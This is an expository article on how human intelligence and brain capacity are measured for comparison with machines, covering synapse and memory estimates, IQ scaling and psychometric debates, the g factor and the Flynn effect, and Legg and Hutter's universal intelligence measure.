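# Measuring human intelligence and the capacity of the human brain for comparison with machines

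## What is compared when brains are compared with machines

Comparisons between the human brain and machines try to measure on one scale an organ of living cells, weighing roughly 1.3 to 1.5 kilograms, and an electronic computer together with the program it runs. Psychologists contribute test scores, neuroscientists counts of cells and connections, and engineers the units in which they rate computers. The practice is about as old as the computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave a figure for the brain's memory in a 1947 lecture, more than a year before the first electronic computer to store its own program ran. The comparison has since become a public question because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that once only people could do, many of them large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce language. Whether these systems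 have reached "human level" depends on what one measures.

### Four meanings of "as capable as a human"

A claim of parity is a claim that a machine equals a human in a stated respect. The comparison may be of task performance, memory capacity, computing power (operations per second) or internal process (the steps from question to answer). People often switch from one of these to another without noticing.

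A simple pocket calculator and a person can both multiply 23 by 47 and get 1,081, so they perform equally well on this task. But the calculator takes a tiny fraction of a second, while the person takes perhaps half a minute. The calculator holds a handful of numbers, while the person remembers a language, hundreds of faces and the way home. Their methods also differ. The person may add 20 × 47 = 940 to 3 × 47 = 141, using a times table learnt at school, while the calculator's circuits shift and add patterns of electrical states.

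Two systems can also follow the same process at different speeds. Someone could write out the calculator's procedure as a list of rules and follow it by hand, going through the same steps far more slowly. Turing called this arrangement a "paper machine" in a 1948 report. He observed that a person with paper and pencil who strictly follows the rules is in effect a universal machine, able to carry out any computation that can be written as rules.

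Turing (1950) also described how a digital computer could imitate a machine that works differently inside. A differential analyser computes with continuously varying quantities instead of digits, so its results are slightly inexact. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will print, but when asked for the value of π, it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. Someone who sees only the typed answers will then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

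*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same point about language models. It warns of an "ascription fallacy", which is inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level behaviour. Its main example is Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur's developers reported that this training brought the model's internal representations closer to human brain activity. The finding is real, but similarity under one method of analysis does not establish that the model and the brain use the same process, since many different internal organisations can produce the same answers.

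Even a claim about performance alone is hard to interpret. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying capacity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who passes by cheating without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails because of anxiety. Psychologists who study people guard against both overestimating and underestimating competence, but the paper argues that researchers who study language models have almost always worried only about overestimating it.

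A machine's test score, like an anxious student's, can understate its ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person believes something untrue. A model may fail because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer the highest probability. Testers also tend to give people instructions and practice trials but give models neither. Firestone concluded that such differences in how testers administer a task can keep a score from reflecting competence, an argument that *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up.

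### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Judging whether a machine matches the brain in memory or computing power requires a description of the brain's parts. The brain's signalling cells, neurons, collect signals on branching fibres called dendrites. When the signals are strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a longer fibre called the axon. Spikes are all or nothing, so a stronger stimulus produces more of them per second, not larger ones. Neurons signal to one another through junctions called synapses. At most synapses, a chemical carries the signal across a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres (billionths of a metre), according to figures collected in *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024). Most hardware estimates of human memory start from synapses because their strength changes with learning.

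The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates how precisely a sample of four can estimate the true mean. The sample mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion, so the 95% confidence interval is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84, and their data give an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found that neither sex, age nor brain weight satisfactorily explains the difference.

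So 86 billion neurons is a reasonable round number, with an error of some tens of per cent. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that about 16 billion of those neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In all three studies it compares, the number of cortical neurons varied by 100% or more from person to person.

The number of synapses is much less certain. Published estimates range from about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) to 10^15, and no one has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. One way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. Nowinski found values from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, and he halves the product because each synapse joins two neurons. With 86 billion neurons, this gives 4.3 × 10^13 synapses at 1,000 per neuron, 4.3 × 10^14 at 10,000, and 1.3 × 10^15 at 30,000.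 Halving is correct only if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. If it includes only incoming ones, the totals should be twice as large.

The top of this range may be too high. The figure of 30,000 comes from samples of cortex, but around 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few incoming synapses each. The bottom of the range looks too low. A standard textbook puts the whole brain at 10^14 synapses, while another source in Nowinski's survey gives 1.5 × 10^14 for the neocortex alone, which is most of the cortex. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites a figure of about 10^14 for the cortex's dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit.

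The other method multiplies density by volume. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, imaged about one cubic millimetre of cortex with an electron microscope and used software to detect about 150 million synapses. Manual checks showed that the software had missed 11% of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to. It had also mislabelled some synapses and marked a few that were not there. The corrected total was about 153 million. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* gives a count of about 16,000 neurons for the same piece, so the ratio is a little under 10,000 synapses per neuron.

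This is probably the most direct evidence on the human brain so far, but it comes from one fragment from one woman with epilepsy. Other researchers use very different densities. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, which describes a computer simulation, uses 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, more than four times the density in the fragment. If the volume of the cortex is rounded to half a million cubic millimetres, the lower density implies about 7 × 10^13 synapses and the higher 3.3 × 10^14.

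### Bits, parameters and FLOP/s

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, such as the two sides of a fair coin. Choosing among N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so picking one door out of eight takes 3 bits and picking one decimal digit takes about 3.32. Predictable events carry less information. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, each toss yields only 0.47 bits on average. This matters in memory experiments because a correct answer that anyone could have guessed is weak evidence of remembering. Eight bits make a byte, which can take 256 values. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and 10^15 bits is 125 terabytes.

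A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in an artificial neural network, set by training. The smallest useful example is a single unit with two inputs, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant:

output = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + b

The unit has three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b. If they are 0.5, −2 and 1, inputs of 4 and 1 give an output of 1. A network with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Writers often compare parameters with synapses because both are connection strengths that change with learning. But researchers can read a parameter from a file as an exact number, whereas they have to infer the strength of a synapse, a living structure, from measurements.

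A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed each second. The unit above needs two multiplications and two additions, or 4 FLOP, so a computer that evaluates it a thousand times a second runs at 4,000 FLOP/s. The person who took half a minute to work out 23 × 47 performed about 0.03 FLOP/s, if the calculation counts as one operation. Estimates for the whole brain are many orders of magnitude higher because they count the activity of neurons and synapses instead of completed calculations.

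### Three kinds of memory capacity

Estimates of human memory differ by factors of a million or more, mainly because they measure different things. Even a simple device can have three different figures for its memory, all correct. Suppose it has 900 switches, each on or off. Its physical capacity, the number of bits that the distinguishable states of its parts could hold, is 900 bits. Because the switches sometimes fail, the designer stores each bit on three of them and uses the majority value. The device can therefore store and recover 300 bits, which is its retrievable capacity. If a tester has asked for 100 of those bits and received them all correctly, its demonstrated memory is 100 bits.

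The brain's physical capacity is roughly the number of synapses multiplied by the bits each can hold. Retrievable capacity depends on how the network stores memories and how much redundancy it needs to tolerate noise, so theorists derive it from models. Researchers measure demonstrated memory by testing people, which gives a lower bound because no experiment tests everything a person knows.

The computer scientist Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, drew much the same contrast between hardware and function. Hardware estimates at the time assumed 10^13 to 10^15 synapses, each storing a few bits. Merkle objected that the brain is highly redundant and that having many synapses does not show that all of them add to memory. He preferred the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate of about 10^9 bits, derived from memory experiments. This is at least ten thousand times smaller than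 the hardware figures, but the two are compatible, as are the 100 and 900 bits in the device with switches.

Nowinski calculated how much storage a complete list of the brain's connections would need. At 14 bytes per synapse, enough to identify the two neurons and the two terminals that meet there, the list for a brain with 86 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron would take about 6 petabytes (6 × 10^15 bytes). This is the size of a description of the brain's wiring, though it is easy to mistake for an estimate of how much the brain can remember.

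### Turing's and von Neumann's estimates

In his 1950 paper Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits (bits), and that he inclined to the lower values. He gave no derivation and named no sources. In his 1947 lecture he had already put the brain's memory at about 10^10 bits, the low end of that range.

Turing believed that the brain used most of its storage to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. This led him to a smaller number for the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits to play it satisfactorily, at any rate against a blind opponent. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. The 10^9 is a guess at what one kind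 of performance requires, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the size of human memory. Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He did not consider speed an obstacle, because the machine parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did.

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann reached a far larger number by an explicit calculation. He prepared it for a series of lectures at Yale that illness kept him from giving, and the unfinished manuscript appeared in May 1958, after his death, as MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* recounts. Von Neumann supposed that a sensory receptor takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second and counted each as one bit. He then treated all of the brain's nerve cells, which he put at 10^10, as receptors of this kind, and took a life of 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

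14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

To get from input to memory, von Neumann also assumed that nothing is ever truly forgotten. He said there was some evidence for this, and that impressions might leave the centre of attention without being erased. He admitted that nobody knew which parts of the nervous system held the memory, so he could not check the total against a count of components.

His result measures signal traffic, so it equals a storage requirement only if the brain keeps every signal that every cell receives, including all the repetition. Merkle, who described the figure as a count of all the impulses in a lifetime, thought it almost certainly too high. Present-day counts of the brain's parts also suggest that it is too high. If 2.8 × 10^20 bits were spread over 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, each synapse would have to hold 280,000 bits, whereas the hardware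 estimates of Merkle's day allowed a few.

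## What intelligence tests measure in people

To study how well people think, which storage estimates such as von Neumann's don't measure, psychologists have given many people the same problems and compared their answers. The result is usually an IQ, a score that ranks a person against others of the same age on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, between 85 and 115.

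### From raw score to IQ

The Wechsler scales have been the most popular IQ tests for more than half a century, and the fifth edition of the adult version, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024. Its main score draws on seven subtests, with tasks such as explaining words, completing patterns and matching symbols to numbers under a time limit. The raw score is the total number of points for correct answers. It means little alone, since 40 points may be a high score on a hard test and a very low one on an easy test.

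A test score gets its meaning from comparison with a group of people called the norm sample. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the norm sample for the WAIS-5. In 2023 and early 2024, the publisher tested 2,020 people in the United States aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band. The sample closely matched the census in sex, ethnicity, education and region. It represents only one country, which matters when deciding which humans "human level" refers to.

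The examiner then finds how the person's raw score ranks within their age band. The publisher's tables convert that rank into an IQ by placing it on the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Suppose a woman of 30 does better than about 93% of her age band. On a normal curve, 93.3% of people fall below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so her IQ is 100 + 1.5 × 15 = 122.5, or 122 or 123 in whole numbers. The bell shape of IQ scores therefore comes from the scaling and is not evidence that intelligence itself has a bell-shaped distribution.

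The score is precise by the standards of psychology. Winter and colleagues give its reliability as 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error. The typical error is then 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or about 2.6 points, so the woman's result is good to within about 5 points either way. Scores at the extremes are based on much less data. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and an age band of 180 people usually includes nobody with a score that high, so the publisher has to extrapolate from the scores of less exceptional people.

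### Why IQ 140 is not twice IQ 70

An IQ of 140 does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. The American psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the standard explanation in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without making them less useful. On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, the numbers are only labels, so any two can be swapped. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records order, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences are also meaningful, but the zero point is a convention. Only a ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, which is needed to say that one value is twice another.

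The ratio between two IQs depends on the scale used to report them. Wechsler subtests use a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. On that scale, an IQ of 140, which is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, becomes 18, and an IQ of 70, which is two below, becomes 4. The ratio rises from 2 to 4.5 although nobody's performance has changed. Similarly, 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

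Equal differences in IQ may not represent equal differences in ability. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. Moving from IQ 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the population, and moving from 130 to 145 past about 2%. Both steps are 15 points, but nothing in the scaling procedure shows that they are equal amounts of ability. Stevens thought that, strictly, psychologists should not compute means and standard deviations from ordinal scores, but he tolerated the practice because it often led to fruitful results.

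The French psychologist Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, claimed less for it than many of his successors did for theirs. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, points out that Binet said his scale only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities and did not measure intelligence.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has raised a more basic objection for decades. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) argued that measuring something means finding its ratio to a unit, which is possible only if the attribute has an additive structure. For length, anyone can check this with rods. If one rod spans two others laid end to end, it must still span them when they swap places. Physicists also have evidence, though indirect, that temperature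 and density are quantities. Whether a mental ability is a quantity is likewise an empirical question, and Michell objects that psychologists built instruments without first investigating it.

Michell blamed Stevens's definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. By that standard, any consistent scoring system measures something. Michell looked up the definition of measurement in 44 books in a university psychology library. Thirty-nine followed Stevens's pattern, and none resembled the definition used in physics.

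Later Michell called the whole field a "pathological science", one that leaves a basic hypothesis untested and disguises the fact. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, conceded a good part of this. Classical test theory, the older framework behind much everyday testing, defines a person's true score as the average over infinitely many imaginary repetitions of the test. No result could contradict that. They defended item response theory, which treats ability as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved property that influences the answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, only the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty matters:

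probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In the Rasch model, someone with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The model would not fit the data if weaker test-takers did better than stronger ones on some question, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh note that researchers regularly reject item response models for poor fit. They also point out that ability and difficulty have separate, additive effects in the Rasch model. This makes it a probabilistic relative of conjoint measurement, the method Michell himself recommends for testing whether an attribute is a quantity.

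They admit, however, that a good fit supports several assumptions at once: that ability is a quantity, that the questions depend on this one ability alone, and that the curve has the right shape. They consider this normal, arguing that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his criticism was of psychometricians, not their models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, still found no serious attempt to test by itself the hypothesis that ability is a quantity.

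Borsboom and Mellenbergh show that evidence can count against a quantitative model of ability, but not that intelligence is a quantity. IQ scaling does not depend on this, because norm tables can be built from rank order alone. An IQ score can therefore support the statement "She did better than 93% of people her age" whether or not intelligence is a quantity, but it cannot support "She is 20% more intelligent than her brother."

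### The positive manifold and g

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Scores on different tests are all positively correlated, a pattern called the positive manifold, and ranking people by a single number makes sense only if this is so. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one.) The English psychologist Spearman (1904) published these figures for pupils at a preparatory school in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. "English" covers all lessons taught in English, including history and geography, and "pitch" is the ability to tell two similar tones apart.

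| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Factor analysis is a way to check whether a few unobserved variables could account for a table like this. The simplest version has one variable, g. Each score is then the pupil's g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

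Three of Spearman's measures are enough to show the method. The loadings of classics, maths and music have to satisfy:

classics × maths = 0.70
classics × music = 0.63
maths × music = 0.51

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives the square of the classics loading, 0.865, so the loading is 0.93. The loadings for maths and music are then 0.75 and 0.68. This proves nothing yet, because three unknowns can satisfy three equations exactly. French provides a check, because its correlation of 0.83 with classics implies a loading of 0.89, which predicts correlations of 0.67 with maths and 0.60 with music. The observed values are 0.67 and 0.57.

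A related technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. For the whole of Spearman's table, this sum, called the first component, accounts for 68% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same method to AI models, gives the usual figure for people as 40 to 60%. Spearman's figure is probably higher because four of his six measures were school subjects. Even when the general factor accounts for 60% of the variation between people's test scores, 40% remains unexplained by it.

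Spearman concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination were the same thing, which was more than his data could support. After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation between them at 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in another. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the corrections must have magnified chance errors. He based his conclusion on an average of 1.00, which he got by combining these results with slightly lower ones from a second formula.

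### What could produce the correlations

g is a statistical summary, and a summary does not explain itself. Krakauer separates psychometric g, which is the pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as "mental energy". Later proposals include the speed or efficiency of the nervous system and a network linking the parietal and frontal regions of the brain.

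The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without any such capacity. Suppose the mind contains many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction p of the processes and another uses a fraction q, they share a fraction p × q. When every process counts equally, the correlation between the two scores is √p × √q, which is a product of two loadings, as in the single-factor model. Spearman's figures for the three school measures would follow if classics drew on 86% of the processes, maths on 57% and music on 46%.

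Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that abilities correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and better reasoning makes new words easier to work out. In a simple case, each of two abilities ends up at its own potential plus 0.3 times the level of the other. If the potentials are uncorrelated, the adult abilities correlate at 0.55.

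Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, makes Thomson's idea of shared processes more specific. It holds that many kinds of tests require the same control processes, such as holding attention and keeping information in mind, as well as processes specific to words or shapes. The control processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will fail it no matter how good their vocabulary or spatial sense is.

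All of these accounts can explain a table of correlations taken at one moment, so such a table cannot show which account is right. The agreement of g across test batteries cannot show this either. Krakauer cites a comparison in which general factors from independently constructed batteries correlated above 0.95. This is good evidence that g does not depend on which tests a psychologist picks. But if Thomson was right, two broad batteries would each sample most of the mind's processes, so their general factors would also agree.

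Evidence about how scores change is more promising. If mutualism is right, a child's gain in vocabulary should help produce a later gain in reasoning, whereas growth in a single underlying capacity would tend to raise both together. Training studies could also help, because an intervention that raised one underlying capacity should improve every test in proportion to its loading, while one that improved a particular process should improve only the tests that use it. Process overlap theory implies that damage to attention or working memory would lower scores on all kinds of tests, more than damage to a process used only for words would.

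### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman noticed that g did not fully explain what two very similar activities had in common. He compared two kinds of Latin exercise with two kinds of French exercise and found that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair. Later researchers found many such clusters of related abilities. The most widely accepted arrangement of them is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom.

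*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) describes ten broad abilities. The best known are fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (knowledge gained through education and experience). Others include working memory, visual processing, processing speed and learning efficiency. Completing a series of geometric figures would be a narrow ability under fluid reasoning.

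An IQ score covers only part of the hierarchy. The seven subtests behind the main WAIS-5 score cover word knowledge, visual processing, fluid reasoning, working memory and speed, which are roughly half of the broad abilities. None of them tests whether a person can recall new material half an hour after studying it. Two people with the same IQ can also have quite different profiles of abilities. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 that a general factor hides informative differences between abilities, and later critics added that the tests favour analytical reasoning over creative and practical thinking.

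### What IQ predicts

The main practical argument for IQ tests is that they predict outcomes such as school achievement. In meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, the correlation between IQ and school achievement ranges from about 0.37 to 0.54. The higher value is corrected for measurement error and for samples in which pupils differ less than in the general population. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that IQ and achievement have in common, which is between 14% and 29%. This is substantial for a single test that takes about an hour, but it leaves most of the differences in achievement unexplained.

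The standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was long 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why they lowered it to 0.31. When an employer hires only high scorers, its staff's scores vary less than its applicants' scores, so the correlation among staff understates the correlation among applicants. Statisticians raise the figure to correct for this. But they based the size of the correction on studies that tested applicants and followed those hired, while about 80% of studies tested existing employees, most of whom had been hired on other grounds. For those studies, the correction was usually far too large.

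Newer data have lowered the estimate again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The raw correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. If two workers are chosen at random, the one with the higher test score would do the job better about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51, and about 57% of the time with 0.22.

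*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes the revision, defending the correction for studies of existing employees and denying that the true figure is much lower than psychologists had believed. The dispute is mostly about how far to adjust the raw correlation, which is weak in the recent studies. Sackett and colleagues now rank structured interviews first among single selection methods, at 0.42.

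None of this settles construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An IQ test may predict school grades because both depend on a general capacity to learn, because both reward reading, practice with abstract puzzles and a willingness to sit still and try, or because of some mixture of the two. The correlation with grades alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

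### The Flynn effect and measurement invariance

Test norms go out of date. Through most of the twentieth century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the one before, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Scores rose by an average of about three IQ points per decade. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* summarises the gains as three to four points per decade for fluid intelligence and two for crystallised. Publishers reset the mean to 100 with each new edition, so the rise appears only when the same people take an old and a new test, or when successive generations take the same one.

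Outdated test norms can matter a great deal to an individual. Since 2002, the US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution bars the execution of people with intellectual disability. The usual guideline is an IQ of about 70. Suppose a defendant scored 73 in 2024 on the previous edition of the Wechsler test, whose norms were then about 16 years old. The standard correction of 0.3 points a year would lower his score to 68. But when Winter and colleagues compared the results of 186 people who had taken both the previous and the new edition, they found a gain of only 1.2 points per decade, and a second comparison of 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. At that rate, his corrected score would be 71.

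At least part of the rise in IQ scores must reflect something other than a general increase in the ability to think, such as longer schooling or greater familiarity with abstract puzzles. Worldwide, scores rose by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013, according to Oberleiter and colleagues. By the norms of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 70, near the cutoff for intellectual disability, and hardly anyone believes that half the population of 1909 was disabled.

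Deciding how much requires measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out the usual model, in which the score on question i is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's ability, λᵢ is the question's loading, αᵢ is a constant that is higher for easier questions, and εᵢ is random error. Invariance holds if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Suppose a puzzle is worth up to 10 points and people of average ability, ξ = 0, used to get 4. If schools start to teach that type of puzzle, α may rise from 4 to 6. The next generation then scores two points higher with no change in ξ, and would seem more intelligent to anyone who compared only the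 scores.

Such failures of invariance are common between generations, according to *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*. Uneven gains also bear on what g is. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, collected between 1957 and 1999. Overall IQ rose by about three points per decade. If the rise had come entirely through g, each subtest should have gained in proportion to its loading, but eight of the eleven did not. Coding, the symbol-matching task, gained more than expected, and vocabulary gained less.

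This counts against the idea that a rise in one capacity raised scores on every test. It does not rule out a single capacity as the cause of differences within a generation. The one-factor model that Giangrande and colleagues used fitted the scores poorly by most measures. In their view, g is a useful index rather than intelligence itself, so people can become more able without a matching rise in g. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* provides similar evidence from Austria, where scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened.

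In several countries, intelligence test scores have recently stopped rising or begun to fall. Oberleiter and colleagues analysed a figural reasoning test that 19,474 German pupils, most of them aged 15 or 16, took in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Scores fell by about five IQ points per decade. The researchers interpret the fall as a real loss of ability because the test passed a strict invariance check, which detects questions that have become harder relative to the others. This interpretation calls for caution because nearly three quarters of the drop came between 2012 and 2018, when the test moved from paper to computer. If working on a screen made all 16 questions harder to the same degree, the check would not detect the change, and scores would fall even if reasoning ability had not.

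Test scores among military conscripts in Denmark, Finland and Norway also rose for decades and then declined, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. In Norway, the sharp falls were in arithmetic and vocabulary. Norwegian researchers suggested that young people now leave calculation to digital devices and that the word lists had become dated. A conscript who doesn't know an old-fashioned word loses the point even if he reasons well.

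## Definitions of intelligence that do not depend on human scores

Norm tables work because people of one age and country form a recognisable population. Machines form no such population, and Insa Cabrera (2011) points out in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* that it is unclear which machines one would average over to give a machine an IQ. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define intelligence for any agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

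### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed dozens of earlier definitions, summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result and wins a dollar if it was right. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count will do better if they are heavily biased. Rewards take the place of instructions, which a rat or a simple program could not follow. The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

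Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with each extra bit, for example from 1/1,024 at 10 bits to 1/2,048 at 11.

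The environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which is scored as wrong on IQ tests. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A rule for choosing between explanations does not obviously determine how much each task should count.

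The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to collect the most reward on average over all environments, scores highest. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, but they suggested that humans might not score high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

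### The reference-machine problem

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the examples of Lisp, a programming language that handles lists compactly, and Prolog, which does the same for logical rules. Suppose that only two environments exist, a game about lists and a game about rules, and that two agents play both. (Real programs would be much longer than these.)

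| | List game | Rule game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Complexity in a list language | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Complexity in a rule language | 5 bits | 2 bits |

In the list language, the list game has a weight of 1/4 and the rule game 1/32. The rule language swaps them:

List language: A = 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.231, B = 0.3/4 + 0.8/32 = 0.100
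Rule language: A = 0.9/32 + 0.2/4 = 0.078, B = 0.3/32 + 0.8/4 = 0.209

A is more than twice as intelligent as B by the first calculation and less than half as intelligent by the second.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They took some comfort from a theorem that limits how much measured complexity can differ between two languages. Any program in one language will run in the other if a translator is put in front of it, so the two complexities differ by at most the translator's length. A hundred extra bits hardly matter in the complexity of a very long string. But the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so a difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, and 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10^30.

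*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, under some permissible choices of language, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first action. In the paper's example, the agent first presses one of two buttons. One leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other to "hell", with no reward at all. A permissible choice of language gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that happens to press the right button then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however capable it is.

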